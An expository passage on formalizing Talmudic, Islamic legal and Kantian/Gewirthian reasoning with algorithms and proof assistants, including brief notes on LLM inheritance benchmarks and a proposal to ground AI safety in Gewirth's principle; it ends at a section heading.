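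The rabbis next try a binyan av from intercourse, which effects both betrothal and marriage. They object that a man can also acquire a levirate widow, a childless man's widow whom his brother may marry, through intercourse but not through the canopy. They then combine money and intercourse as model cases. The power to redeem tithe cannot explain betrothal, since intercourse lacks it, and neither can the power to acquire the widow, since money lacks that. But money and intercourse both bring some benefit, and the canopy does not. The rabbis add a third model case, the document, and face the objection that all three can take effect against a woman's will. Rav Huna answers that money can do so only in acquiring a Hebrew maidservant, never in marriage.

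*Logical Hermeneutical Principles as the Building Blocks of Non-Deductive Inferences*, the sequel by Abraham, Gabbay and Schild, reports the results for the later steps. At each step, the algorithm gives the same answer as the Talmud.

| Step in the passage | In favour of 1 | In favour of 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kal vachomer from money | Fewer factors and parts | None | 1 |
| Money redeems tithe | Fewer parts | Fewer points and reversals | Open |
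| Binyan av from intercourse | Fewer points | None | 1 |
| Intercourse acquires the widow | None | None | Open |
| Money and intercourse combined | Fewer reversals | None | 1 |
| Both bring benefit | Fewer reversals | Fewer points | Open |
| The document added | Fewer reversals | None | 1 |
| All three can work against her will | Fewer reversals | Fewer points | Open |
| Money cannot do so in marriage | Fewer reversals | None | 1 |

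The algorithm also solves an old puzzle about how the rabbis treat objections. Rav Huna could have defended his conclusion by claiming either that the canopy is stronger than money or that betrothal is easier to effect than marriage. Money's power over tithe undermines only the first claim, so one would expect the rabbis to fall back on the second. They almost never do, and treat the whole argument as refuted. Matrix abduction has only one argument, because any explanation has to account for the whole table. This is the best evidence for the method, since it explains a habit that the rabbis do not clearly explain themselves.

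### A refutation that reverses the result

Bava Metzia 41b discusses people who look after someone else's property. An unpaid keeper is not liable if a thief steals it, but is liable for misappropriating it. A paid keeper is liable even for theft, so by kal vachomer he is liable for misappropriation too. The objection is that an unpaid keeper who falsely swears that a thief took the property pays double, and a paid keeper does not.

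If the translator adds double payment as an extra column, the question stays open, as with tithe. But Abraham and colleagues also consider replacing the theft column with double payment, because both concern liability when property is stolen. The unpaid keeper's row is then 1, 1 and the paid keeper's is 0, blank. Filling the blank with 0 makes the two columns identical, so the simpler explanation is now that the paid keeper is not liable for misappropriation.

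One Talmudic opinion answers that paying the plain value without an oath is a heavier liability than paying double with one. To express this, the paper keeps both columns and changes the entries for double payment from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, which makes the kal vachomer valid again. The new numbers come from the paper's interpretation of the Talmud's answer, and the algorithm could not have produced them.

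### Dayo and the size of a conclusion

The Mishnah, the older layer of the Talmud, discusses damage by animals in Bava Kamma 24b–25a. If an animal eats or tramples something ("tooth and foot"), its owner pays nothing if this happens in a public place and full damages if it happens on the injured party's property. If an ox gores ("horn") in a public place, its owner pays half the damages.

| | Public place | Injured party's property |
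|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot | 0 | 1 |
| Horn | ½ | ? |

Rabbi Tarfon said that the owner of the goring ox should pay in full for damage on the injured party's property, where the law is stricter. The Sages answered with the principle of dayo ("it is enough"), that a conclusion may not go beyond the case it comes from. The owner pays half the damages for goring in a public place, so he also pays half on the injured party's property. Kal vachomer alone sets only a minimum, and dayo makes that minimum the maximum too.

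Rabbi Tarfon then argued from a different case. He said that goring is more serious than trampling, as the rulings for public places show, and that trampling on private property requires full payment. The Sages gave the same answer as before. Their answer is harder to understand this time, because he was now extending a ruling of full payment.

In the lecture *Session on Sparks of Derash Logic*, Abraham uses exam marks to show why the direction matters. One student gets 40 in history and 80 in physics, and another gets 70 in history. The second student should get at least 70 in physics if physics is easier than history, and at least 80 if the second student is abler than the first. The Talmud nevertheless applies dayo to both directions or to neither.

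A table limited to 0 and 1 cannot express this dispute. If the translator enters the half payment as 1, for "liable", the table matches Rav Huna's and the answer is again 1. Rabbi Tarfon and the Sages would both accept that answer, since they disagreed only about the amount. Abraham and colleagues therefore allow ½ as an entry and compare three fillings instead of two. Abraham lists continuous values, such as exam marks, as future work. Wiseman (2010), in *A Contemporary Examination of the A Fortiori Argument Involving Jewish Traditions*, argues that setting the amount requires a further decision about the circumstances of the actual case. If so, adding values to the table would not remove the need for a judge.

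### Chains of inference in the law of sacrifices

In most of Jewish law, a conclusion that the rabbis have inferred counts as settled and can serve as a premise for another inference. Sacrifices are an exception, because Rabbi Yochanan reports in Zevachim 49b–51a that in sacred matters one may not draw an inference from a conclusion that was itself inferred. Franks explains in *The Realm of the Sacred* that this rule withdraws the general permission to chain inferences, so the rabbis have to justify each combination separately.

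Two of the rules are textual. Hekeish transfers a law between two things the Torah mentions side by side, and gezeirah shavah transfers a law between two passages that share a word that seems unnecessary.

| A conclusion reached by | as a premise for hekeish | as a premise for gezeirah shavah | as a premise for kal vachomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hekeish | No | No | Yes |
| Gezeirah shavah | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
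| Kal vachomer | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Both disputed entries depend on an example that starts from tithed grain, which is not sacred, and ends with a sacrifice. Ravina thought a sacred conclusion was enough to make the example relevant, and Mar Zutra did not. For those who reject the example, the passage leaves the kal vachomer entry open, although Franks records it as a no. The passage also gives no firm answer on chains involving binyan av.

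Several of these answers come from applying kal vachomer to the rules themselves. For example, a kal vachomer can build on a hekeish, even though another hekeish cannot. Since a gezeirah shavah can build on another gezeirah shavah, surely a kal vachomer can build on a gezeirah shavah too. Written as a table with the rules as rows, this argument has the same form as the canopy argument.

The rabbis needed two attempts to show that one kal vachomer can build on another. They first argued from the fact that a kal vachomer can build on a gezeirah shavah. According to the Tosafot, a body of medieval commentary, the Talmud rejects this proof because the rabbis had just established that fact by kal vachomer, so the proof already used the step it was meant to justify. Rashi, the leading medieval commentator, thought that the proof justified too little, because anyone who later chained two such inferences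 would also be relying on this proof, which was itself a chain. The rabbis then argued from the link between hekeish and kal vachomer, which they knew from an earlier teaching, and the Talmud accepted this argument.

Franks shows that the rabbis' way of comparing rules does not lead to contradictions, though it easily could have, since they seem to treat any difference they can find between two rules as a sign of strength. Their oddest standard, whether a rule can build on itself, follows logically from another standard they use.

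In mathematics, as in the Mīmāṃsā calculus with its cut rule, a proved statement can be used in any later proof, however it was proved. But in sacred law, the reasoner has to remember how each ruling was learned and whether its subject is sacred. A plain table of 0s and 1s does not contain this information, because an inferred 1 looks the same as a 1 from scripture. A program for the law of sacrifices would have to label every entry with its origin.

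### Who chooses the columns

Abraham and colleagues give an obviously bad kal vachomer that has the right form. Ruthie likes jazz and hates novels. Esther hates even jazz, so she surely hates novels. With "hates jazz" and "hates novels" as columns, this produces the same table as Rav Huna's argument, and the algorithm would fill in a 1. Abraham and colleagues reply that the columns must be relevant to each other, but someone has to judge their relevance before the algorithm starts. Franks even denies that the rabbis required an obvious connection between the strength of a case and the law they transferred to it.

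The wording of a column also affects the result. Suppose someone labels the column "leaves the marriage incomplete" instead of "completes marriage". Money now has a 1 in that column and the canopy has a 0. If the blank is filled with a 0, the two columns are identical and need one point, but if it is filled with a 1, they need two. The algorithm therefore outputs 0, meaning that the canopy does not effect betrothal, although no fact has changed. Abraham and colleagues justify their wording by arguing that betrothal and marriage both create a marital bond, so 1 should stand for creating it. This argument is sensible, but it depends on knowing what marriage is.

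Rav Huna's final victory depends on a similar choice. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the table should in principle have one column for taking effect against a maidservant's will and another for taking effect against a wife's, but they follow the Talmud in treating the maidservant as irrelevant. If they had kept the old column beside the new one, a 0 in the blank would have made the old column identical to the betrothal column and saved a point, and 1 could not have won outright.

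### Whether simplicity was the rabbis' criterion

The rabbis argued about which case was stronger and what was special about it, without counting factors or drawing diagrams. In the canopy passage, the algorithm reproduces their verdicts but replaces their reasons with a general preference for simple explanations. That preference fits some of their arguments well, especially the combination of money and intercourse, where it is simpler to suppose one cause of betrothal than two.

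The particular measures are harder to defend as rabbinic. Abraham says that he and his colleagues chose the three measures of the diagram "more or less arbitrarily", with advice from graph theory. He reports two confirmations. First, binyan av from two texts comes in three kinds, depending on whether the arguments it combines are kal vachomers, analogies or one of each, and a different measure turned out to decide each kind. Second, the group could not get the right answer from one large table for two or three days and considered giving up the model, until they found that they had entered a 0 by mistake. This suggests that they could not make the method fit just any data, though it is only one episode.

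Abraham and colleagues also adjusted their method to account for the dissent of Rabbi Yehuda, who rejected some generalizations from two model cases because each model had a special stringency of its own. They suggest that he gave the fifth measure, the number of strengths, the same weight as the others. By their own figures, this would make him reject a generalization that combines a kal vachomer with an analogy, but not one that combines two analogies, because there the fifth measure also supports the conclusion. Yet they count both among the kinds he disputed.

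The evidence is also narrow. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Non-deductive Inferences in the Talmud* (2010), the model explains "all the major instances" of the three rules. The summary tables in the two articles cover fifteen comparisons, all from the canopy passage or variations on it, and in two of these Abraham and colleagues changed the law to get the pattern they needed. They discuss several other passages, but mention that Talmudic literature contains hundreds of kal vachomers. A stronger test would apply the model to passages not used in building it, with tables drawn up by people who do not know which answer the algorithm will give.

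Such a test would also need a rule for what counts as failure, because the model could never be shown wrong if every mismatch were treated as the commentator's mistake. The Tosafot ask why the argument about the goring ox does not fail, given that trampling is a more common kind of damage than goring. The algorithm finds no refutation, and Abraham and colleagues call this apparent failure "a great success of our model". The verdicts agree in this case, since the Tosafot go on to answer their own question.

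In *Judaic Logic*, Sion (1995) doubts that Talmudic inferences always rest on good reasoning. He validates several forms of a fortiori argument, but finds that most rabbinic methods are far from deductive and that many, though not all, are "unnatural and arbitrary constructs". If he is right, an algorithm that matched every Talmudic verdict would reproduce the arbitrary ones too.

Abraham says in the lecture that formalization is worth doing only if it helps people understand the material. He also says that the algorithm imitates how a rational person would reason and will make the same mistakes. For a specification, the algorithm's most useful answer may be "open", because a machine that gets this answer can pass the case to a person instead of guessing.

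## Islamic law: finding the cause of a ruling and computing with it

Islamic jurists also extend rulings from decided cases to new ones, by an inference called qiyās. In the standard example, the Qur'an forbids *khamr*, which in its narrow sense is wine from grapes, but does not expressly forbid date wine. A jurist who forbids date wine by qiyās starts from the ruling on grape wine, identifies its legal cause (ʿilla) as the power to intoxicate, and finds the same feature in date wine. The last step is easy once the jurist knows the cause, so formalizing qiyās mostly means formalizing how jurists find the cause.

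A cause has to be general enough to apply to new cases, but not so general that it applies to too many. *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem* (Abdelwahab, Daghbouche and Shannan, 2014) gives an example about penalties. The Qur'an requires a person guilty of manslaughter to free a Muslim slave. A husband who has vowed that his wife is unlawful to him must also free a slave, but the Qur'an does not specify the slave's religion. Scholars inferred that the slave must be Muslim in both cases, because both acts are forbidden. But if the cause is that the act was forbidden, the slave must also be Muslim for every other offence whose penalty is freeing a slave.

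Abdelwahab and colleagues treated qiyās as a deduction that a machine could carry out completely. Abdelwahab's later *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026) classes it as induction, which supplies the general rules that deduction then applies. The second view fits the wine example better, since jurists who disagree about date wine are disagreeing about the rule.

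### Examination and division

One classical method for finding the cause is al-sabr wa al-taqsīm, "examination and division". The jurist lists the features that might explain a ruling and eliminates those that do not. For example, grape wine is forbidden, and it is a liquid, comes from grapes and intoxicates. Water is also a liquid and fresh grape juice also comes from grapes, but both are permitted, which leaves intoxication as the cause of the prohibition.

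Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Ṣabr wa al-Taqsim*, turns the method into an algorithm that works on a truth table. The main example is tayammum, a dry ablution with clean earth that can replace washing with water before prayer. A simplified version of the Shāfiʿī school's rules uses five yes-or-no variables:

- h: the person is in a state of minor impurity;
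- w: water is available;
- u: the person has a valid excuse;
- t: the time for prayer has begun;
- d: suitable earth is available.

These give 32 combinations, and the table has a ruling for each. Tayammum is permitted in only three.

The algorithm tries every partial description of a case. A description can include a variable as true, include it as false or leave it out, so there are 3⁵ = 243 descriptions. If all the rows that fit a description have the same ruling, the description becomes a rule. "There is no water" fails this test because its rows disagree. "The time for prayer has not begun" passes, because tayammum is ruled out in all 16 of its rows. The algorithm then discards any rule that contains a shorter rule with the same ruling, which leaves six:

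- Permitted: h, t, d and no water.
- Permitted: h, t, d and an excuse.
- Not permitted: no impurity.
- Not permitted: the time has not begun.
- Not permitted: no suitable earth.
- Not permitted: water and no excuse.

Both rules for permission contain h, t and d, so the algorithm classes these as conditions. What is left over in each rule, the lack of water or the excuse, is a candidate cause. The whole table reduces to one formula:

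permitted ↔ (h ∧ t ∧ d) ∧ (¬w ∨ u)

In *Al-Ghasali*, Abdelwahab (2026) converts such formulas into Horn clauses, which are rules with a list of premises and at most one conclusion. "No water" and "an excuse" each imply "there is a cause", which together with the three conditions implies "permitted".

Engineers have simplified switching circuits by an equivalent method since the 1950s. Unlike that method, the algorithm only checks whether rows agree, so it can extract rules for all five classes of act in Islamic law, from obligatory to forbidden, without reducing them to two.

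It is less successful at capturing what a cause is. For a jurist, the cause explains the ruling, but the algorithm treats whatever differs between the rules for permission as the cause. Without the column for excuses, only one such rule would remain, and nothing in it would distinguish the lack of water from the three conditions. Abdelwahab acknowledges that a jurist has to say which feature is the cause when there is only one rule.

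A bigger limitation is that the table must be complete before the algorithm starts. Consider a small table for drinks:

| From grapes | Intoxicates | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grape wine | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | Grape juice | Permitted |
| No | No | Milk | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Date wine | ? |

The algorithm returns "intoxicates" if the missing ruling is "forbidden", and "from grapes and intoxicates" if it is "permitted". Elimination had not excluded this combination, because neither water nor grape juice has both features. Someone therefore has to decide about date wine before the algorithm can find the cause, whereas in qiyās the jurist finds the cause in order to decide about date wine. (Matrix abduction, the method for the Talmud, is meant to fill in the missing ruling.) Jurists also disagreed about the missing ruling, since those of the early Ḥanafī school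 allowed moderate amounts of some fermented drinks not made from grapes.

The algorithm is still useful for summarizing law that a school has already settled. It can also compare schools by showing which rows of their tables differ.

### Closed and open chapters

Abdelwahab restricts the method to "closed chapters", topics of law in which a finite list of concepts can describe every future case. The translator must fix the body of sources, adopt the definitions in one school's reference text, and supply a ruling for every row. These conditions are demanding, but they make the claims precise. The results describe one school's law as it stands in one text.

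Even a closed chapter applies to an unlimited number of situations, because its concepts are abstract. The tayammum table has a single column for "excuse", which could cover illness, injury or fear of bandits near the well. Abdelwahab adopts as an axiom that some mapping turns each real case into a row of 0s and 1s, and that the ruling depends only on this row. The algorithm starts after this mapping, so it doesn't resolve open texture, and somebody still has to decide whether a mild fever is an excuse.

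Ritual law is the best candidate for a closed domain. Abdelwahab argues in *Al-Ghasali* that revelation has fixed its concepts, so no future jurist can invent a new kind of prayer or fast. New circumstances such as space travel are supposed to fit the existing categories. But an astronaut in low orbit sees about sixteen sunrises a day. The fixed vocabulary still includes the variable "the time for prayer has begun", but it does not determine the variable's value in orbit.

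Abdelwahab is more cautious in the paper on legal causes, writing that not every chapter need be closed, and that a chapter must be reopened if a new case requires a concept outside the list. The need for a new concept may be hard to notice, because a clerk can always fill in the existing columns for a new case and the program will return a ruling. Only a jurist who finds the ruling wrong will suspect that a column is missing.

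*Al-Ghasali* represents a closed chapter as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each combination of values is a state, and the ruling for each state is stored in advance, so answering a question takes the same short time however complicated the original reasoning was. If the order of actions matters, as it does for ablution in the Shāfiʿī school but not in the Ḥanafī school, the translator adds a variable for it.

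Tables double in size with each new variable, so Abdelwahab splits the law into modules. In a simplified example, purification has five variables, prayer adds three and pilgrimage adds two. One table for all ten would have 1,024 rows. If each module passes only its final verdict to the next, three tables with 56 rows in total are enough. This fails when a later module depends on why someone is pure, such as whether they used water or earth, and the translator then has to pass on more than one value.

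Other parts of the law are much less suitable. In *Theoretical Foundations*, Abdelwahab says the law of sale or marriage may involve dozens of interacting variables. A single table with thirty variables would need more than a billion rows, each with a ruling. Commerce also keeps producing new kinds of contract, so the list of concepts is less likely to stay fixed.

### From an Arabic question to a ruling

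*Theoretical Foundations* describes a system that takes a question in classical Arabic and derives a ruling in three stages. The first is grammatical. Classical Arabic marks a noun's role by its ending, so in "Zayd sold the house to Amr for a thousand", the nominative ending identifies Zayd as the seller and the accusative identifies the house as the goods. Amr and the thousand are both genitive, but their different prepositions identify Amr as the buyer and the thousand as the price.

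The next stage builds an action structure with an identifier, the root of the verb, the participants and their roles, and any other attributes. The system then turns this structure into facts for a rule engine written in Datalog, a language of Horn clauses. Datalog rules cannot create new objects, so they can produce only finitely many conclusions, and the inference always stops.

Abdelwahab follows one question through the system. A user says that he is sick and in a state of minor impurity, that the time for the afternoon prayer has begun, and that he has clean earth but no water. He asks whether tayammum is permissible. The engine has this rule:

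tayammum is permitted ← the person is sick; the person has a minor impurity; it is time for the afternoon prayer; there is no water; there is clean earth

All five premises match, so the answer is yes. But this rule differs from the table in the paper on legal causes, where either a lack of water or an excuse is enough. The rule requires the person to be sick and also lack water, so it does not cover a healthy traveller in the desert or a sick person who has water but cannot safely use it. It also applies only to the afternoon prayer.

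The rule may be a simplified illustration, but it also affects which case descriptions the system accepts, because the system generates its grammar from its rules. A description must supply material for every premise of some rule. If this were the only rule, the system would reject the healthy traveller's description as inadmissible and never reach the question of permission. An engineer would need to distinguish cases the law forbids from cases the system cannot read.

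*Al-Ghasali* adds a language model only to word the explanation. The program restricts the model's output to facts from the program's record of the case, joined by neutral phrases such as "because of". In the example, the permitted output is a single sentence saying that the user's tayammum is valid because of the absence of water and the presence of dust. This restriction prevents the model from inventing a cause, but a fixed template would have produced the same sentence. A wrong entry in the table would appear unchanged in the explanation.

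### Inheritance as algebra

Inheritance has the longest record of translation into mathematics. Al-Khwārizmī wrote his book on algebra around 830. Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that its second half deals with legal questions, mainly inheritance, and that every legal problem in it reduces to a linear equation.

In one classical problem, a man leaves two sons and bequeaths to a stranger a third of his estate less a quarter of what one son receives. Let the estate be 1, each son's share x and the stranger's legacy w.

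1. 2x + w = 1, because the shares make up the whole estate.
2. w = 1/3 − x/4, from the will.
3. w ≤ 1/3, because a bequest may not exceed a third unless the heirs approve.

Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives 2x + 1/3 − x/4 = 1, so 7x/4 = 2/3 and x = 8/21. The legacy is then 1/3 − 2/21 = 5/21. The two sons receive 8/21 each and the stranger receives 5/21, for a total of 1. The legacy is below the limit of 7/21.

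This translation loses very little. The law states the shares as fractions, words such as "son" and "third" rarely need interpreting in such a case, and anyone can check the answer by substitution. The method also covers every problem of the same form, because a procedure exists for solving any finite system of linear constraints over the rational numbers.

Kinship, not the equations, determines who the heirs are. Defining kinship requires recursive rules, such as the rule that a person's ancestors are their parents and their parents' ancestors. Abdelwahab notes in *Al-Ghasali* that a table with a fixed set of yes-or-no columns cannot express such rules for family trees of arbitrary size. Datalog can express them and applies them until no new relationships follow, but the program must then derive answers rather than just look them up.

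Sometimes the legal fractions add up to more than the whole estate. If a woman dies leaving a husband and two full sisters, the husband's share is a half and the sisters' joint share is two-thirds, for a total of 7/6. The equations for these shares are inconsistent with line 1 of the example above. Sunni jurists reduce all the shares in proportion, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. Twelver Shīʿī jurists give the husband his full half and the sisters the rest. Either division can be computed with algebra, but the equations don't determine which one applies, so a specification has to name the school.

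Researchers have also used inheritance cases to test language models because the answers are exact. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, tested models on Arabic cases from the QIAS 2025 competition. A majority vote of Gemini Flash 2.5, Gemini Pro 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 reached up to 92.7% accuracy and came third. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) evaluated seven models on inheritance problems and found specific reasoning failures and broader limitations.

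The competition's inheritance questions were multiple choice, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer without a correct derivation. *MAWARITH* (2026) is harder because the model must write out intermediate steps, apply the legal rules and compute the final shares. Current models are stronger than those of 2025, so these tests are a poor guide to how well they would do. But even at 92.7% accuracy, a model would divide about one estate in fourteen wrongly, while a conventional program makes no such errors once it has the right heirs and rules. It would be sensible for the language model to read the family's account, a person to confirm the list of heirs, and the program to do the arithmetic.

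### What the proofs cover

Abdelwahab's papers contain many theorems about correctness, completeness and termination. Most are conditional, and the conditions contain nearly all the claims about law.

| Result | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of rules | The algorithm finds every minimal rule in the table | The table has the right columns and rulings |
| Stored rulings | A finite set of cases needs only a finite automaton | No future case needs a new concept |
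| Unambiguous grammar | Each phrase fits at most one slot | The system has chosen the right construction, and no two of its slots look alike |
| Rule engine | Inference stops and follows from the rules | The rules state the school's law correctly |
| Inheritance | Linear constraints are decidable | Jurists have settled which constraints apply |

The proof that the grammar is unambiguous depends on the assumption that the slots in a construction all have different grammatical markings. If a phrase fitted two slots, those slots would have the same marking, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is valid, but some Arabic verbs do not satisfy its assumption. The verb for "gave" takes two accusative objects, so in "he gave Zayd a house" the recipient and the gift have the same marking, and the proof does not apply. A formal system for the law of gifts would need another way to tell them apart.

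The completeness proof for inheritance is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't depend on anything in Islamic law. A theory is complete here if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Abdelwahab defines the theory as the set of all sentences true in a particular structure, a space of rational coordinates, and any theory defined this way is complete. Decidability is the more useful result, because it guarantees that a program can determine whether any given sentence is true in that structure.

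"Complete legislation" is a different idea, which Abdelwahab and colleagues based in 2014 on the traditional conviction that every religious case has a ruling. *Theoretical Foundations* makes this a property of a closed chapter, which is complete if every question it admits has a ruling in the rule base. An engineer can check a small chapter for completeness, but only against the translator's list of admissible questions.

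Abdelwahab acknowledges that the guarantees of unambiguous and fast parsing apply only to fully vocalized text, which includes the short vowels that ordinary Arabic writing leaves out. A program could add these vowels automatically, but a single wrong case ending could assign someone the wrong legal role and produce an incorrect ruling. People also have to write the rules, connect each logical predicate to a grammatical construction, and list synonyms for every chapter, such as the different ways to say that the time for prayer has begun.

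Empirical testing has barely started. The 2014 project built prototypes for two chapters on purification. The plan for the full system begins with a proof of concept for one small chapter, such as tayammum. A more informative test would give the finished program questions that jurists have already answered and that its designers have not seen, because the two versions of the tayammum rule show that a mistake in the law can remain even when every proof succeeds.

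### Causes in debate

*Unfolding Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence* (Rahman and Iqbal, 2018) approaches qiyās through the work of Abū Isḥāq al-Shīrāzī, an eleventh-century jurist. It describes qiyās as a family of "co-relational inferences" and explains its meaning in epistemic and dialectical terms. On this kind of account, anyone who claims that a feature is the cause of a ruling must defend that claim against an opponent.

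Debate can bring in arguments that go beyond fitting the decided cases, as the example of date wine shows. Suppose one jurist proposes intoxication as the cause of the ban on wine, and an opponent proposes fermented grapes. The jurist can answer that wine vinegar also comes from fermented grapes and is permitted. The opponent may then propose the combination of grapes and intoxication, which fits every decided case, so the jurist needs a different kind of argument. The jurist can point out that the Qur'an connects wine with hostility between people and neglect of prayer, which drunkenness causes whatever the drink was made from.

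That argument fills the blank in the table of drinks, but the table has no place to record it. Jurists call the fit between a cause and the aims of the law its suitability. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the algorithm cannot judge suitability and leaves that judgment to the jurist. The extracted rules can therefore pass the test of verdicts but do poorly on the test of reasons. A record of the debate would do better on reasons because it would include the objections and replies. It would not guarantee a single answer, since two competent jurists may still disagree after the debate.

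Appeals to purpose can also change which facts matter. The jurist al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) explained public interest as the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The ban on wine protects the intellect, which is a further reason to extend it to other intoxicants. Jurists who reason from public interest may also depart from an established rule. For example, someone looking after another person's property is normally not liable for losing it unless they were at fault. Many jurists nevertheless made craftsmen liable for goods that customers left with them, because customers could rarely prove fault. A table built on the older rule would have a column for fault but none for whether the keeper was a craftsman, so it would give the old ruling for craftsmen until someone added that column and worked out the rulings again.

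## Kant and Gewirth in a proof assistant

The Islamic jurists disagreed about the reasons for rulings whose authority they all accepted, whereas Kant and Gewirth had to argue for the principles themselves. So besides checking whether the principles are consistent and what else they require, as with a body of commands, the translator has to find out whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. If it doesn't, the translator must either report that the argument fails or add a premise the philosopher might have rejected.

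### How LogiKEy works

Benzmüller and colleagues designed a framework called LogiKEy for this kind of work. It has three layers: a logic, a theory written in that logic, and an application such as the ethical reasoner of an autonomous system. LogiKEy defines the deontic logic inside higher-order logic, a classical logic that can quantify over properties as well as individuals. Higher-order logic already has good theorem provers, so users don't have to write a new one for each deontic logic. Each formula becomes a property of possible worlds. For instance, ◇p ("possibly p") becomes the property that a world has if p is true in some world accessible from it. The user still writes ◇p, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL works with the definition.

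Two tools then test the theory. Sledgehammer sends a statement to several automatic provers, which look for a proof. Nitpick looks for a small model that either makes all the axioms true, which shows that they are consistent, or makes a proposed theorem false. Either search can end without an answer.

Benzmüller and colleagues demonstrate the tools on European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Suppose a contract also requires the company to keep lawfully processed data, and it has processed Peter's data unlawfully. These rules have the same structure as the broken promise. In standard deontic logic (SDL), Nitpick found no model, and the provers derived an obligation to kill Mary, whom the rules do not mention. In a dyadic logic, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a countermodel to the obligation to kill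 Mary.

Later work has extended the method. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) applies it to the Act's article on prohibited AI systems, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* uses it to check language models' reasoning. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) explains that other proof assistants could replace Isabelle, and begins to prove inside Isabelle that an embedded logic matches the original.

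### From "I act" to everyone's rights

Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency tells agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized his argument for it. These are the main steps:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I have chosen.
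2. That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. Every agent who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

The encoding must combine several logical devices. "Any purpose whatsoever" requires quantifiers over purposes as well as people. The rights require an obligation operator. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller take this operator from Carmo and Jones and define "a has a right to p" as "it ought to be that nobody interferes with a's having p".

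To handle the word "I", the formalization also uses the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between the context in which someone uses a sentence and the possible world in which we evaluate it. Here, a context consists of an agent and a world. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it isn't a necessary truth, because the speaker could have been somewhere else. Kaplan calls a sentence valid if it is true in every context, evaluated at the world of that context. This suits Gewirth's argument, whose steps are supposed to hold for anyone who thinks them through, even though nobody has freedom or well-being necessarily.

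### The gaps and their repairs

The attempt to prove the conclusion showed that Gewirth's stated premises were not enough. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller made four main additions:

- **Agency.** Anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in every context.
- **Seeking the good.** If something is possible, it is obligatory given that it is good for someone in every context.
- **Ability.** If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. The familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" was too weak for the proof.
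- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible.

With these additions, Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick finds a model of the axioms with one context, one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent.

The proof is an achievement because it replaces a vague dispute about whether the argument works with a list of statements to accept or reject. Some are easy to reject. For example, the axiom about interference implies that if an incurable disease makes someone's well-being impossible, some individual must be interfering with that person's well-being. The formalization also makes step 5 stronger than Gewirth did. He argued that I must claim the right from my own point of view, but the obligation operator doesn't represent points of view, so the formula means that nobody ought to interfere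 with me.

The axiom about seeking the good causes the most trouble. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller acknowledge that they added it to make the proof correct, and call it the weakest premise they could find. Let V mean "it is true in every context that". The axiom is then:

◇p → O(p / V(p is good for a))

It is much stronger than it looks:

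1. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(A/B) implies that A and B are true together in some world.
2. So if p is possible, "p is good for a in every context" is true in some world.
3. That statement covers all contexts, so it has the same truth value in every world. It is therefore simply true.
4. Every possible state of affairs is therefore good for every individual.

The published proof relies on this result. It derives a good purpose from the new axiom rather than from the premise "I act for a purpose", and no step leading to the right uses that premise. The axioms therefore give the same right to an individual who never acts. Under the axioms, it is also possible for people to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is good for everyone too, and the remaining steps prove that everyone has a right to lack them. Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations, so this is not a contradiction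 and the consistency check could not reveal it.

Moving the condition outside the operator solves the problem:

(◇p ∧ V(p is good for a)) → O(p/⊤)

A duty now arises only if p really is good for the person in every context. The proof still works, but it needs the premise that I act for a purpose, and the right to lack freedom no longer follows.

Even with this repair, a critic can accept every step of the proof and still deny that valuing something creates any duty for other people. This objection matters for *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023), which proposes basing AI safety on Gewirth's principle. It argues that an AI system may lose its alignment with human values as it develops but can only become more rational, so its ethics should depend on its rationality. It cites the Isabelle proof as the formal check that Kornai had called for, though it describes much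 of its proposal as a research plan. But the proof shows only that a rational agent who accepts the axioms must accept the conclusion. A machine could value its own goals, deny that anyone ought to let it pursue them, and remain consistent.

### Kant's formula as an axiom

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, represents a maxim as three parts: the circumstances C, the act A and the goal G. An example of a maxim is "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money."

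Singh builds the formula from a few definitions:

- A person wills the maxim if they do A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.
- Any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The last line is the Formula of Universal Law. It could not be a theorem of Carmo and Jones's logic, which contains general rules about duty but nothing about universalizing. Nitpick confirmed this with a countermodel containing one person and one world. Singh therefore added the formula as an axiom, and Nitpick then found a model with one world and two people, so the extended logic is consistent. This encoding assumes Kant's principle and derives its consequences, so unlike the Gewirth proof, it does not test the argument for the principle.

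### Lying, joking and the murderer at the door

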